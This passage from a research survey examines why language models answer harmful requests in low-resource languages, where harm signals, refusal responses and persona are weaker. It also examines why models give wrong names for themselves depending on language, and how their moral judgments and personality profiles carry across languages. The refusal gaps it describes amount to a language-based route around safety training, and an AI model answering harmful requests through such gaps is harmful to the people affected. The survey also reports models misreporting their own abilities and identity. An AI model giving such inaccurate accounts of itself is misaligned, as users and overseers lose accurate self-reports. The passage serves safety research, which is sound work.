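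Aziz and colleagues designed their study to distinguish the first two. They calculated one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and measured how far requests in the other languages lay along it. They calculated the probability that a harmful request would score higher than a harmless one, which would be 50% if the model had no information about harm. This probability was above 85% in most languages, including several in which models rarely refused. So the models had a good deal of information about harm that did not lead to refusals.

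But harmful requests also scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore be easy to separate in Swahili even if most of both score too low for the model to refuse. Whether such a model has failed to recognise harm depends partly on how recognition is defined, since it has the information but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

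If weak signals were the only cause, strengthening them should solve the problem. The researchers built a classifier that labeled each request as harmful or harmless. They added the harmfulness direction for harmful requests and kept it from influencing the answer for harmless ones. They adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Across the six low-resource languages, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 to 54.5 points. The examples were especially important for Llama, whose gap shrank when the researchers used only data from high-resource languages.

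The models seem to have still answered some requests for different reasons. The classifier had mistaken 94% of the requests that Gemma answered for harmless ones, which fits poor recognition. For Qwen, it had correctly classified 68% as harmful, and the model answered them even with the harmfulness direction added, which fits a weak refusal response. Llama was evenly split between the two patterns. The classifier is the researchers' tool and not part of the models, so its mistakes only roughly indicate what a model fails to recognise.

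*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the harm signal is weak in one multilingual model. When the researchers added a harm direction at layer 10, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. The intervention worked best between layers 5 and 10 and much less well by layer 14, so refusal is probably determined around layers 11 and 12.

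A refusal direction taken from the position where the model begins its answer restored refusals in at most one of five cases. It seems to reflect a decision the model has already made. In this model, then, a strong enough harm signal does lead to refusal in Indian languages. The samples were small, and the uncertainty range for the 65% figure is 50% to 78%.

Behavioral evidence also suggests that models can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it unsafely. When Azime and colleagues asked AfriqueQwen3.5 9B to label requests in African languages as safe or unsafe, it scored 90.6 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, but its answers to such requests scored only 55.1 for safety. However, asking a model to label a request prompts it to look for harm, and an ordinary user's message does not. Poor writing may also have lowered the model's safety score.

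Training can apparently strengthen the refusal response in these languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* describes training the connections that lead to refusals in several languages, and gives examples of harmful requests in Swahili and Korean that the model answered before the training and refused afterwards. The model refused harmless requests about as rarely as before. This fits the account of a weak response, though the training could also have improved how the model recognises harm.

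The evidence for a weak persona is less direct. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's default state is further from the English assistant pole in low-resource languages, and that steering towards the pole reduced harmful answers. But they tested only requests that also told the model to play an amoral character, which is where the persona should matter most. The refusal studies mostly used requests with no character to play.

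Successful steering also doesn't show what caused the problem in any of these studies. Moving a model towards the assistant pole might produce more refusals even if the persona was never weak, just as adding a harm signal might make up for a weak persona.

Gemma's performance in Swahili is some evidence against the persona account as a general explanation. Yoo and colleagues found that the persona direction depended on web share about as strongly in Gemma 2 27B as in Qwen3-32B. If a weak persona were the main cause of missing refusals, Gemma should also fail to refuse many harmful requests in Swahili, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma refused 86% of them. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different sizes of Gemma and different Qwen models.

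The persona account also predicts problems beyond refusals, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance. The poor results on false-premise questions in Khmer and Lao fit this prediction, but they are equally consistent with models being weaker in those languages in general.

None of these studies measures harm recognition, the refusal response and the persona in the same model. To separate the three, researchers could give one model plain harmful requests in many languages and measure each request's position along a harm direction in the early layers, a refusal direction in the later layers, and that language's Assistant Axis. They could then test which position best predicts refusal after accounting for the other two.

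The researchers would also need to steer with each direction at equal strength. The directions may overlap, since refusing is part of what sets the assistant apart from other characters, so they should first remove from the assistant direction whatever it shares with the other two. If the remainder still restored refusals to harmful requests, left harmless ones unaffected and made the model more willing to admit ignorance, that would be good evidence for a weak persona. If it had no effect but the harm direction restored refusals, improving the persona would be the wrong remedy for that language. The answer could well differ between Gemma and Qwen, which seem to fail for different reasons.

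## What models call themselves in different languages

An assistant's name is the easiest part of its self-description to compare across languages, because a researcher only has to ask for it. Most recent models answer correctly. Some give a competitor's name, and for several of these the answer depends on the language of the question.

### How often models give the wrong name

In March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name* presented the answers of 102 models to questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude when the user wrote only "hi". The introduction says 36 models claimed to be a different model at least once, while the results section says 38. The correct number is probably 38, since the results also count 64 models that never did, which brings the total to 102.

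A follow-up later in the year covered 190 models and eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each model answered eight short questions five times in each language, with no system prompt. About 8% of the answers gave a name other than the official one. The rate was lowest in English and highest in Japanese. About 60% of the models made this mistake at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, so a minority of models account for most of the errors.

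Whether some models gave a wrong name depended on the language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave them at high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish, but not in Chinese.

ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, published by a company that routes developers' requests to many models, has a newer set of 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. Overall, 84.5% of the answers gave the right developer, 8.2% named a different one, and the rest gave no identity or refused. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

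| Model | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent hy3-preview | 98.2 | 64.5 | 59.1 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Code | 97.3 | 70.9 | 57.3 | 10.0 | 65.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.3 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 66.4 | 87.3 | 100 |

The first three are from Chinese companies. Tencent's model almost always gives its name correctly in Simplified Chinese but almost never does in French. GPT-5.5 did worst in English, but its errors there were missing names, because it never identified itself as another company's model.

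Across its 48 models, ZenMux found on average the most correct answers in Simplified Chinese (90.7%) and the fewest in Korean (80.7%), with English at 87.6%. In the follow-up sweep, English scored best. The choice of models could explain the difference, because 28 of ZenMux's 48 come from Chinese companies. ZenMux also counts refusals as failures, while the sweep counted only wrong names. An average over models therefore shows little about a language, and patterns within single models are more informative.

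Sixteen of the models in ZenMux's data, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, identified themselves correctly in every answer, in all of these languages. Newer models can be worse at this. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified itself correctly 96.6% of the time, but its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so only 8.4% of the time and usually named OpenAI as its developer.

### Problems with asking for a name

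Companies that host models sometimes add hidden instructions, which may include a name. To detect these in the follow-up sweep, the researcher sent each provider a one-word message and checked how many tokens the model received. This check excluded 58 of the 238 available models, and the researcher ran another ten models directly. A hidden instruction of a few tokens could still have passed the check.

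A model can give the wrong name for itself more often through one provider than another, even without hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic and Amazon, but significantly more often through Google's cloud service. The weights should be the same in all three cases, so some of the errors must depend on how a provider runs the model.

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the names from the answers in the sweep. This is simpler than judging whether an answer is harmful, but names can appear in unfamiliar forms. In one Japanese answer, a Google model called itself GPT-4o and spelled out the pronunciation in Japanese characters.

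The questions are also shorter and more direct than many that people would ask. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. Researchers could collect questions about product names in the same way.

The most important gap is in the choice of languages. The follow-up sweep and ZenMux's data cover only languages with a lot of text online, so neither shows what models call themselves in Swahili or Yoruba.

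### Where the wrong names come from

One possible source is the text that models learn from before they become assistants. When ChatGPT was the only famous chatbot, a model trained to be an assistant would often identify itself as ChatGPT. Documents now describe many assistants, and the most familiar one depends on the language. An assistant writing in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek than one writing in English is. That would explain why Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always names DeepSeek when it names another company's model in ZenMux's data.

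The language of a prompt can affect other choices in this way too. The website Amplifying compared which software vendors three models picked when given the same requests in English and in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 5 picked vendors that serve mainly the Chinese market 0.7% of the time in English and 19.8% in Chinese. For the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the share rose from 1.8% to 30.5%. A Chinese prompt seems to make a model draw on what people write in Chinese, wherever its developer is based.

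ZenMux found that OpenAI was the most common wrong answer in all ten languages, including Chinese. If the text in each language were the only influence, Chinese companies should be the most common wrong answer in Chinese. OpenAI's share of the errors was still lowest in Simplified Chinese.

A second possible source is distillation, or training on another model's answers. If those answers include "I'm Claude", the new model may learn the name along with the skills. It should then give the same wrong name consistently. In the follow-up sweep, at least 95% of the wrong names that Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave were Claude, and Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot AI of training on Claude's outputs. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but claimed more than a dozen different identities, which looks more like having no settled name.

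A model that consistently gives another model's name only suggests distillation, because it could have learned "I'm Claude" from chatbot replies that people post online. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation, since a developer can train a distilled model to give the right name. Kimi K2.6 named itself correctly in 99.7% of its answers in ZenMux's data.

The third explanation is that developers train a model on its name mainly in one or two languages. This fits Qwen2.5 and the three Chinese models in the table, which do best in Simplified Chinese. It also fits the gap between the two Chinese scripts. Tencent's model falls from 98% in Simplified characters to 65% in Traditional, although the language is nearly the same. If the model had stored its name as a fact available in every language, the script should hardly matter. A similar failure appears in *CLM-Bench*, where a new fact taught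 in one language often didn't carry over to another.

These explanations can work together, because too little training in a language can leave a model without a stable name there, and it then takes one from the documents or the distilled answers. An experiment could separate them by training some copies of an open model to use an invented name in English only and others to use it in several languages, then asking every copy for its name in all of those languages. If the English-only copies gave the invented name in every language, English training would be enough to teach it. Otherwise, their wrong answers would show which names the model falls back on in each language.

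### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more general account of where an assistant's character comes from in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In their account, each example used to train the model as an assistant then works like evidence about which character the assistant is, making characters who would have given that answer more likely and the others less likely.

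The result is a probability distribution over possible assistants, which the conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues describe this in words, but it can be written as

P(persona | training, conversation) ∝ P(persona) × P(training | persona) × P(conversation | persona)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last two factors are treated as independent given the persona. The language of the question is part of the conversation, so it can change which assistant is most likely.

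Suppose that, after training, a model assigns a 95% probability to the assistant being Claude and 5% to it being DeepSeek, and that a question in Chinese is 20 times as likely in a conversation with DeepSeek as in one with Claude. When the model sees such a question, the weights become 0.95 for Claude and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for DeepSeek, so the probability of DeepSeek rises to 1 / 1.95, or 51%. If better training had reduced the initial probability of DeepSeek to 0.1%, the same question would raise it only to about 2%. A developer could therefore nearly eliminate the errors in Chinese without changing any of the Chinese documents.

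Yoo and colleagues use this model to explain why personas might differ by language. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence current assistants. They also give an example of a language model learning about an assistant from description alone. Researchers trained a language model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

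The account explains Tencent's hy3-preview less well. If training in Chinese were evidence about a single assistant, it should also have made the right name more likely in French. The model could instead have learned that the assistant has one name in Chinese and another in French. Marks and colleagues allow for this, because they don't claim that the assistant is one consistent character in every context. But then the account fits whether or not a name carries over between languages.

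Researchers could make the prediction more precise by giving a base model the opening of a conversation with an AI assistant in each language and recording which names it produces. If the account is right, the wrong names that the model gives after assistant training should mostly be those the base model often produced in that language.

Separate evidence supports the claim that characters form in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior from 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. The main findings also held in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model.

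If a model forms its characters this early, the languages in its pretraining text could well influence them. These four directions are for general traits, though, and a model could learn what a trait like sycophancy is from almost any kind of text. A product name is much narrower, since a model can learn that it is called hy3 only from text that gives it that name.

### Same judgments, different name

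When Claude calls itself DeepSeek, it may be getting only its name wrong while otherwise remaining the same character. A model can mark its own messages correctly, as the self-index experiments found, without knowing what it is called. But Claude could also be becoming a different assistant. Under the persona selection model, a conversation that makes DeepSeek's name more likely could make DeepSeek's other traits more likely too.

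A model's manner and its name seem largely separate, since a model can have a recognisable style and still attribute its writing to another model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) described a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text, where guessing would give 20%. The patterns survived when another model translated the texts. Models are much worse at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text, and the models were strongly biased towards guessing GPT or Claude.

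But translating a finished text differs from writing in another language. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) provide better evidence about the latter in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, because they asked eight models for moral judgments in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They used up to 105 short stories about acts ranging from acceptable to clear violations, but only 45 in Korean and French.

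The researchers asked each question in two opposite ways, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Their score for a story is

s = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

Here q₁ is the share of clear answers that call the act wrong when the question uses the word "wrong", and q₂ is the share that call it wrong when the question uses "right". If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Averaging cancels out a general tendency to agree or disagree with the question.

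A model's scores on all the stories form its judgment profile in a given language. Most profiles look alike because every model scores the clear violations harshly, so Huang and colleagues subtracted the eight models' average score for each story in each language. Suppose a model scores a story 0.8 in German, where the average is 0.6, and 0.5 in Japanese, where the average is 0.3. Its scores differ, but it is 0.2 harsher than average in both languages. The researchers also subtracted the model's own average so that being harsh in general would not count as a match.

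Eight models in six languages give 48 profiles. For each profile, the researchers found the most similar of the other 47. In 39 cases, the closest match came from the same model in another language. By chance this would happen about five times, since only five of the other 47 come from the same model.

The result depends on how the models answer. When they chose between two written-out judgments, 39 of the 48 profiles matched, but when they answered in a free sentence, only 15 did. Free sentences more often produced the most extreme possible scores, which leaves less room for small differences between models, but Huang and colleagues did not establish that this caused the lower count. Without subtracting the averages, the count for the written-out judgments was 25 instead of 39.

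Some models were also much more consistent than others. Correlations between GPT-6.1 Sol's adjusted profiles in different languages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, while those for Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 0.14 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues warn that recognisable profiles are not evidence of an internal state that is independent of language.

The study also doesn't show that judgments stay the same when a model gives a different name, because its models were not asked who they were. Three of them are also in ZenMux's data, where they almost never named another company. To test this directly, researchers could ask Claude Opus 4.8 for its name in Simplified Chinese and then for its judgments. They could compare the conversations in which it said "Claude" with those in which it said "DeepSeek", and both with DeepSeek's own profile. If its judgments were closer to DeepSeek's when it gave that name, the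 model would have taken on more of DeepSeek's character than just the name.

Huang and colleagues found that on plain yes-or-no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language, but by different amounts. A model could therefore answer "yes" to "Are you Claude?" more often in one language without being more inclined to identify as Claude. To account for this, the follow-up naming sweep included three invented names, such as Solace. Among the real names, models accepted Qwen most often and almost never accepted Mistral or Llama.

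### Personality tests in more than one language

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, totaling 157 questions, in Chinese and English. Each model answered the full set five times in each language.

A classifier trained on the models' answers in English or Chinese could often identify which model had written an answer in the other language. It was up to 78% accurate when trained on English and tested on Chinese, and up to 73% in the other direction, compared with 11% for guessing. When it was trained and tested on the same language, the best accuracy was about 84%. Most of the differences between these models therefore persist across the two languages.

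In Chinese, the models still tended to score higher on loyalty, respect for authority and extraversion, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. GPT-5.4 changed least. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), extraversion scores on one questionnaire were on average 8.2% higher in Russian than in English. Such differences may come partly from translating the questionnaires, because a word like "loyal" can have different associations in each language. The differences in Chinese fit the finding that Qwen's Assistant Axis is unusual in that language, but Shao and colleagues did not test a Qwen model.

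Unanswered questions may be more informative about how models describe themselves. After up to five attempts, 17.2% of the questions in English had no valid answer, compared with 9.5% in Chinese, and all nine models had more unanswered questions in English. For Kimi K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Missing answers were most common for traits such as extraversion and emotional stability, which are hard to apply to an AI. The models may more readily treat themselves as an AI in English and answer as a person would in Chinese. However, these figures count statements that a question doesn't apply, refusals, and badly formatted answers together, so a difference in formatting could produce part of the gap between languages.

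No comparable evidence exists for low-resource languages. The closest behavioral measure is how often Qwen3-32B fully played its roles in the study by Yoo and colleagues. A questionnaire would be just as hard to interpret, since a strange answer in Swahili could reflect either a different persona or a misunderstood question.

Models can also misreport which languages they know. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Welsh, then correctly translated a Welsh sentence into English. Qwen 3.5 397B did the same with Asturian, a language of northern Spain. These are single examples, and translating from a language is easier than writing in it. But a researcher who chose test languages based on the models' answers would have left out two that the models could at least partly understand.
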